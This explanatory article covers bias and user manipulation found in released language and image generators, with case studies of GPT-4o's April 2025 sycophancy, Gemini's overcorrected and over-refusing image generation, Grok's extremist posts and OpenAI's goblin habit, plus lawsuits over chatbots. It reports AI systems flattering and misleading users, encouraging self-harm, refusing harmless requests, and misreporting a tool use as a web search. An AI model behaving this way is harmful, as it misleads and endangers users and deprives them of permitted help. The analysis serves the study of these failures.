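# Bias and user manipulation that surfaced after the release of language and image generators

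## What bias and manipulation mean here, and how a generator is built and released

A generator is a model that produces text or images in answer to a request. Products built on generators, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, have repeatedly shown biases, or flattered, pressured and misled their users, in ways that became known only after their public release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

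### Bias

Bias is a systematic difference in output between groups, viewpoints or sources that the task gives no reason for. For example, if a thousand people request a job reference based on identical facts, with only the candidate's first name changed, and the letters for women are less enthusiastic on average, the generator is biased. A single less enthusiastic letter would not be enough to show this. A request for a portrait of a medieval English king gives a reason for a narrow range of faces, but a request for a picture of a doctor does not. Bias also includes a systematic departure from a stated standard of accuracy, such as when a generator of historical scenes repeatedly includes people who could not have been there.

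### Manipulation, with or without intent

Manipulation is influence on a user's beliefs, feelings or choices that bypasses or exploits the user's judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals, supplies facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person room to weigh them. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person weighs it, but a manipulator avoids that test by exploiting a common error of thought or misrepresenting the facts. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a salaried job and start a business, the chatbot can persuade with figures on how long the user's savings would last, which the user can check. Praising the user's rare courage can also lead them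 to resign, without any discussion of their savings.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three kinds. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, but people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, and those are hard to miss. The second defines it as tricking someone into a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, which fits flattery well but peer pressure badly. The third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, though most of its proponents claim only that some manipulation is like this. "Bypassing or exploiting" is broad enough to cover both trickery and pressure, but it should not cover every appeal to emotion. A graphic warning about smoking moves people by emotion without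 obviously manipulating them, and so does a chatbot that is merely kind.

Whether manipulation requires intent is disputed. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition, and several philosophers also require an intention. But a computer system can come to behave manipulatively without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a website's interface and keeps those that increase purchases or time on the site. Some of those versions may work in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could deny that this is manipulation, call it manipulation in a looser sense, or trace it to a designer's carelessness, and the entry does not choose among these views.

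Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe two ways a model can learn to manipulate people. It may imitate manipulative passages in the human text it is trained on, or its training may reward manipulation. In their account, a system has an incentive to change something about a person if a causal path runs from the system's actions, through that change, to the system's reward. When the reward is a click or an approving rating, the path runs through the user's state of mind, so anything that raises the user's opinion of an answer raises the score, whether or not the answer deserves it. An incentive does not always lead to manipulation, because during training the model may never produce the behaviour that would exploit it. If the model does produce flattery that earns a reward, training reinforces it just as it reinforces a good explanation,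 and the model need not have a purpose for this to happen.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent could include accidents. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system that misleads someone by chance from one whose behaviour forms a systematic pattern aimed at some outcome. They call such a pattern "intent", in a technical sense that does not imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. To establish intent, a tester would often need to know what the system is optimising and how it represents the world, and the researchers considered both hard to determine in language models. A tester can count how often the pattern appears in a model's answers without knowing either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines also apply the Act's ban on manipulative techniques where the provider did not mean to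 manipulate anyone, but only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever an attempt at manipulation works against someone's capacity to reason, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes a belief or an action and the change leaves the person worse off. Before release, a developer can reliably observe how a model behaves but can hardly observe its effect on the public, so tests mainly measure manipulative behaviour. This is adequate only if that behaviour predicts outcome harm, and in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success.

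### From training data to a product

A text generator starts as a network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, while an image generator learns from pictures and their captions. This stage is called pretraining. That writing includes sales pitches, propaganda and prejudice, and a model that predicts it well can reproduce them.

Post-training then shapes the model's manner and conduct. In OpenAI's description, the model first trains on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers combine several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Harm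 arises when a signal rewards the wrong thing. For example, the April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The finished model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, before the user's message. Changing these instructions is much faster than retraining, and OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's on a Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy before it could swap the models. System prompts can also do harm. Akbulut and colleagues used them to give Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, in some conditions with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, and found that the model could produce manipulative behaviour when prompted.

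Products add other software around the model. Memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, search brings in web pages, and some image products rewrite a request before the image model receives it. All of these change the model's input, so they can introduce faults that the model would not show by itself. A rewriting step that adds variety to every picture of people will also add it to a picture of the men who signed a particular treaty. Search can pass on the slant of the pages it retrieves. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a companion app, where a chatbot plays a friend, partner or character, the software also supplies a persona, and the user's attachment to that persona can make pressure from the chatbot more effective.

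After release, people use the product in ways its developer did not plan for. By May 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen much less of a year before and had not treated as a primary focus. Developers also keep changing a model after its first release. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, each with new post-training, so a few months after a version passed its tests, people were using a slightly different model.

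### The checks before release

A pre-release evaluation is any test that a developer runs on a model before offering it to the general public. In May 2025, OpenAI listed its own evaluations, which include offline test sets and hands-on testing. Offline test sets are fixed collections of prompts that staff use to check whether a new version is better or worse at mathematics, coding and conversation. In hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff who know the company's standards of conduct talk with the model at length to catch oddities that automated scores miss.

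Safety evaluations can block a release. At that time they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but they also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it added tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. Red teamers probe defences against known harms and look for new ones. The last step was an A/B test to find out whether people liked the change. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new model, and the developer compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else.

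Flattery gets through this process fairly easily. The safety evaluations that can block a release mostly test how the model responds to an attacker, while a sycophantic model harms a user who is cooperating with it. The A/B test exposes ordinary people to the model, but it largely measures their approval, so flattery that pleases them will register as an improvement.

OpenAI has since added another check, called deployment simulation, which it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent real conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. They can then estimate how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use. After release, the corresponding tool is the audit, a systematic test with chosen inputs and a fixed measure, run by outsiders or by the company itself.

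### Three ways past the checks

A harm is unforeseen when nobody thought of it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) announced that Google had paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after inaccurate and offensive results. He wrote that Google's efforts to show a wide range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show ..." (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*).

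A harm is unmeasured when people knew about it but no release test measured it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's deployment evaluations measured it.

A harm is overruled when someone saw a warning sign but the release went ahead. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the April update felt slightly off, but the company launched it because test scores and user reactions were good.

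One release can fail in more than one of these ways, as GPT-4o did. Catching an unmeasured harm requires a new test, but if decision-makers overruled warnings about a harm, the developer needs to change who can stop a launch. "Unforeseen" is a somewhat suspect label because it usually relies on the developer's own account of what its staff had considered.

### Why developers expected surprises

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers would keep meeting behaviour they had not foreseen. They held that developers can forecast a model's overall performance much better than its specific behaviours. Overall performance here means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss *L* falls as a power of the resources *x* used in training (computing power, data or model size), so that *L* ∝ *x*<sup>−α</sup>,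 with α a positive constant. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a developer can extend the line to predict the loss of a model that has not been built yet, provided that all the resources grow in step.

The line doesn't predict whether the model will be able to add. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of what a model might write, so performance on it can change abruptly even when overall performance changes smoothly. They compare performance on a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

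Their other argument, which bears more closely on bias, is that a generator accepts any input, so some of its behaviour stays unknown until someone asks for it. To demonstrate this, they gave language models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and had the models predict who would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this use, and they oppose it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, and a fair algorithm's would be 1.

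The models' skill at addition jumped, but the racial disparity rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters upwards, and the toxicity of their text also rose smoothly with size. A developer who had measured the disparity or the toxicity along the way would have had some warning. With bias, then, it may be harder to think of what to measure than to predict how it will change as models grow.

Forecasts of specific behaviours have improved since. Using deployment simulation on its GPT-5 series, OpenAI estimated how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Those 20 kinds had to be listed in advance, but an automated search of the simulated replies would also have found an unlisted one, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a web search.

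## Developers' own accounts of faulty releases

When faults in a released generator cause an outcry, its developer sometimes publishes an explanation. These explanations are often the only public source on the training signals, test results and launch decisions behind a fault. OpenAI has explained GPT-4o's sycophancy, Google has explained Gemini's pictures of people, and xAI has explained two episodes in which its chatbot Grok posted extremist claims. OpenAI has also traced in unusual detail the cause of a harmless fault, frequent mentions of goblins.

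### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another user, who reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted the user was a divine messenger.

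OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and feedback on the GPT‑4o update for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in general use for three to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In a brief first explanation published within days, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of 2 May described several changes combined in one update, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had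 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model learns from the combined score, so adding a signal can weaken the influence of an existing one. A flattering answer might lose a little on the primary signal but gain more from the clicks. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The update passed its offline tests and did well in the A/B test. OpenAI chose it from many candidate versions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily, a measure that had become important to the company. Users' approval thus affected the model twice, first as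 a reward in training and then as a standard for choosing between finished candidates, so the A/B test could not independently check the training feedback.

The objections came from hands-on testers who found the model slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had told the company HH felt off, and three employees told the paper that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in the channel without recording it as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, the team had already identified the problem, and OpenAI's published account makes the warning seem vaguer than it was.

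OpenAI launched the update anyway, and a week later it called that decision wrong.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the restored version, a March update known as GG, which OpenAI kept to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The worst version ran for three to five days, but a milder form of the fault was present before it and remained afterwards. GPT-4o stayed ChatGPT's default model until August.

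### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. By 20 February, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures on social media, including racially diverse Nazis. Others reported getting images of non-white people when they asked for the pope or medieval Viking warriors. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the tool also often thwarted requests for images of white people. By 23 February, Google had paused all generation of images of people.

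Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the pause, gave two causes. The tuning meant to make images show a range of people did not allow for exceptions, and the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He did not describe how the tuning worked, so his account leaves open whether Google had changed the model itself, rewritten users' requests, or both.

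The tuning was a response to a real problem. Google's users live all over the world, and Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. A model trained on pictures in which most doctors are white men will tend to draw white men when a user asks for a doctor. A developer can correct this by adding an instruction to vary race and gender, which works when the user has left those details open. But the race and gender of the American Founding Fathers are historical facts, so the same instruction that reduces bias between groups makes pictures of them inaccurate.

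Researchers reproduced this trade-off outside Google. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark that measures how far instructions to diversify the people in an image distort the demographics of participants in historical events. The paper also proposed a remedy in which the system first gathers historical information about who was present, then uses it to write the image instruction. This adapts the correction to the request, which Google's tuning had failed to do. Raghavan stated much the same rule after the incident, saying that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for.

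The refusals have a different origin. Google had also tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and a model that learns to refuse such requests can also refuse acceptable ones. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but he did not explain why requests for white people so often failed. Those failures led conservative commentators to accuse Google of bias against white people.

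Users found the fault, and several accounts agree that Google's testing was too narrow. At an event in San Francisco, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because its testing was not thorough (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Google had added pictures of people only after several internal reviews, but that these had not covered all the ways the feature could fail. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Brin said the new version was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered, which is limited reassurance because the original failure lay outside those cases.

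### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok runs partly as an account on X, the social network Musk also owns, where users prompt it by tagging it in a post. Both incidents involved this account, and xAI blamed both on the instructions the model received.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement posted the following night and quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the replies the same day, and by the next day Grok appeared to be working normally. Reviewers were supposed to approve changes to the prompt, but someone had circumvented that review, according to the xAI statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White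 Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, disclose any consequences for the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review them. Less than two months later Grok misbehaved far more seriously.

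On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Users soon complained that it had shifted to the right, and Fortune (2025) connected the complaints to new instructions for Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025), some of its replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

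xAI's apology, posted late on 11 July, gave a precise timeline. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the model had added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. Staff saw the offensive posts on the morning of 8 July and switched the account off at about 3:13 that afternoon. The instructions were active for some 16 hours, and for at least three of those xAI already knew that something was wrong.

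To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see how its output changed. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok set aside its other values to engage the user, and made it reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

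xAI stressed that this fault was independent of the underlying language model, and reported that no other service using its models had failed. Musk's own explanations varied. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the blame on users and sits awkwardly with the unprompted Nazi references. On 12 July, the day after xAI's apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025). The foundation model is the large pretrained network on which the product runs. Musk was complaining about left-wing answers as well as antisemitic ones, and he expected a future model with different training data to do better.

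These two explanations conflict less than they seem to. xAI's ablations varied the instructions but not the model, so they can show that three lines triggered the posts, but not that a different model would have praised Hitler when given the same lines. Testing that would have required running different models with the same instructions, and xAI published no such comparison. An instruction to be blunt and match a thread's tone contains no antisemitism, so the content had to come from the model's training, the posts it was answering, or both. Musk's remark is also unproven, but it fits this better than the claim that the fault had nothing to do with the model.

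Grok 4, which xAI launched the same week, provided further evidence that the problem went beyond one piece of old code. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found viral posts about the earlier "MechaHitler" failure and gave "MechaHitler" as its name. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, recorded that xAI tried to fix this by adding more lines to the prompt, including one that told Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from Musk's stated beliefs.

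xAI's statement also described its routine tests. Staff evaluate each new model alone, connect it to the X account, and then test the whole system, including its prompt, with red teaming and a range of simulated users. xAI did not explain why these tests had missed the old instructions. It did report that, after the fix, staff had simulated the threads that triggered the offensive posts. A similar simulation of hostile threads before the update might have caught the fault. Outsiders could not check how thoroughly xAI tested its models, since xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, as Fortune (2025) reported. The prompts on GitHub were no help either, because Willison found that the lines xAI blamed were not among those it had published.

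### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 series developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it is a good example of how training spreads a behaviour that no one requested, because OpenAI could trace it from a reward signal to the output that the public saw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff did not find this especially alarming at the time.

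A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time an analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would probably have spread more evenly.

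The prompt explained part of this concentration, but not why goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare how each reward signal had scored answers to the same training problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If the words had not affected the scores, the figure would probably have been closer to half.

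This still did not explain why goblins appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy, since OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Staff therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the prompt presumably started much lower. The same network produces the answers under every personality, so training that makes a phrase more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

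OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and the model then writes more answers that mention them. If developers reuse those answers as examples in a later round of training, the model learns the habit again, even without a reward for being nerdy. OpenAI found many such answers in the training examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

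OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause. When employees tried the new model in Codex, they immediately noticed references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Some users still encountered them, and *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes one who found that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". The problem had by then lasted more than five months in public use, and OpenAI thought it might have started before GPT-5.1.

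The evidence is strongest that the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of creatures, because the reward scores directly record what training favoured. The spread to other personalities is an inference, and OpenAI wrote only that its evidence "suggests" transfer. The two rates could have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward that favoured creatures under every personality. Later figures give some support to transfer. Mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, so the prompt had been producing many of them. But they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, so by then the model was producing them without the prompt. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would test transfer more directly, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

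### How each fault passed the checks

OpenAI did not test GPT-4o for sycophancy before launch, and it overruled the testers who objected. Methods for such a test existed, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines already discouraged the behaviour. A test might have changed the launch decision by giving the testers a number to set against the A/B results.

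The Gemini fault was easy to foresee, because a tester needed no special insight to ask for a picture of a Viking or a pope. Google presented it as unforeseen, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company predicted it. Google's reviewers may have concentrated on requests where the correction was supposed to help, such as those for doctors and football players, when they also needed to test requests where it should have had no effect. The model's caution may not have been present at launch, because Raghavan wrote that it grew over time.

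The May incident at xAI does not fit any of these categories. According to the company, a person bypassed the review, so no check ever examined the altered prompt. This is a failure of access control, and more evaluations would prevent it only if the software refused to deploy a prompt that had not passed them. The July incident was unforeseen in the narrow sense that nobody expected old instructions to return. But after February and May, xAI knew that a few lines in a prompt could make Grok post extremist claims to the public. That broader danger is better described as unmeasured, since whatever tests xAI ran did not catch the effect of the instructions Grok received that night.

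Before November 2025, OpenAI had not foreseen the models' habit of mentioning goblins, and nobody would have thought to test for it. OpenAI then counted the mentions, but apparently no release test tracked them, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often. Employees noticed the habit in GPT-5.5 before launch, and the company released the model with an instruction to suppress it. That was a reasonable decision for a harmless quirk. The same sequence would be much more worrying if the reward had favoured something harder to notice, such as a slight tendency to agree with the user.

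### What a company's explanation can establish

A developer's account is usually the best evidence of a fault's internal causes. Outsiders could have counted goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but only OpenAI could compare the scores its reward signals had given those answers. Only xAI could remove lines from a hidden prompt and run the same system again. Such accounts are most believable where they embarrass the developer. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts, so that admission deserves more trust than its description of the restored version as balanced.

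The accounts are also selective. OpenAI listed usage patterns among its A/B measures but did not mention that people returned more often to the flattering version, which employees disclosed months later. It also did not mention that it had cut its safety workforce in the preceding year. Georgetown Law lists those cuts among the causes of the incident but does not show that the departed staff would have caught the problem. Google did not reveal how its tuning worked. xAI did not explain who changed the prompt in May or how instructions it had retired came back in July. Each company traced the fault to something it could remove or adjust, such as an update, a tuning rule or a few lines of text. These explanations may all be correct, but they are also the most convenient kind for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

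No outside body has confirmed the developers' main claims about what caused the faults. Journalists can question employees, as the Times did, but they cannot rerun the training. If an account is detailed enough, researchers can test it on other models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how habits trained under one system prompt carry over to others, uses a goblin habit as one of its test cases. Such work can show that the mechanism OpenAI described is possible, but not that it operated in GPT-5.4.

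Developers' published accounts cannot show how common such faults are, because they are not a fair sample of faulty releases. OpenAI, Google and xAI explained their faults after users had made them notorious. Even the goblin report, which OpenAI presented as a research finding, came out only after people had discovered the odd instruction in Codex and begun joking about it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI had known about the habit for months by then. A fault that is less funny or less conspicuous, or that users cannot recognise from their own conversations, is much less likely to lead to a public explanation.

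## Reports from users, journalists and courts

At first, mainly users posting screenshots and reporters trying out new products were the outsiders who exposed faults in released generators. Since 2024, families and state attorneys general have increasingly done so through lawsuits, which quote conversations that would otherwise have stayed private.

### Early cases, 2016 to 2023

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from them. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. In an apology, Microsoft executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" for this one. Because these users were provoking Tay, the episode revealed little about how it would have responded to cooperative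 users.

Users of Lensa, a photo app that became popular in late 2022, only uploaded selfies, which the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into stylised portraits. Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, received 100 portraits. She was topless in 16 and wore very skimpy clothes in another 14, while the app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and explorers. Prisma Labs, the app's developer, blamed the unfiltered internet pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. Heikkilä's 100 portraits are better evidence than a single image would be, but they show how the app depicted only one woman.

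Users of Replika, a companion app, complained in app-store reviews that its chatbot made unwanted sexual advances. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of a working age check. When Luka restricted erotic conversation after the order, other users protested that their companions had turned cold. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

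In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine Bing, built on an OpenAI model. When a user asked for film showtimes, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and told him he had not been a good user. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that in chats of 15 or more questions the model could become repetitive or be provoked, and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The company then limited conversations to five questions.

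Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. But ordinary use had produced a warning about hostile replies before the launch. Microsoft had tested earlier chatbots called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's support forum that Sydney was rude. That version may have run on a different model, and the staff who approved the launch may never have read the post.

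### Character.AI

On Character.AI, users talk with chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had formed an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot and that it had encouraged him to kill himself. Moody's describes the suit as the first to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot (*Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*). Garcia's product claims concerned the app's design, including its lack of age checks and reporting tools, more than any particular version of its model.

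The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the US Constitution protected its messages as speech. In May 2025 the court let the main claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much it decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question remained open. According to Moody's, the court accepted product claims about the app's features but not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before the court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

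Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, in a complaint with many of its specific allegations blacked out. On 7 October 2026 its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version, which describes conversations from 2025. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, describes one chatbot insulting a user who was unhappy with their appearance and another encouraging a user to self-harm. The company has said it prioritises users' safety, but it did not immediately respond to Reuters about the new filing. Google said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

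Reuters noted that the circumstances behind the quoted chats are unclear. A distressed child may have typed the messages, or an adult may have posed as one to test the app. Both cases would show that the app could produce such replies, but only the first would show that a child received them. The filing also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company had been told of this behaviour at least nine months before Kentucky sued.

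### Families against OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

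On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and saying it hoped to improve them. In court it denied the allegations. It attributed the harm, to the extent that anyone could identify a cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which quotes its answer.

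In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle questions the suits have in common and does not indicate who is right. Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines and other plaintiffs, traces the suits in its *Case Update* to GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had made more flattering in April 2025. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

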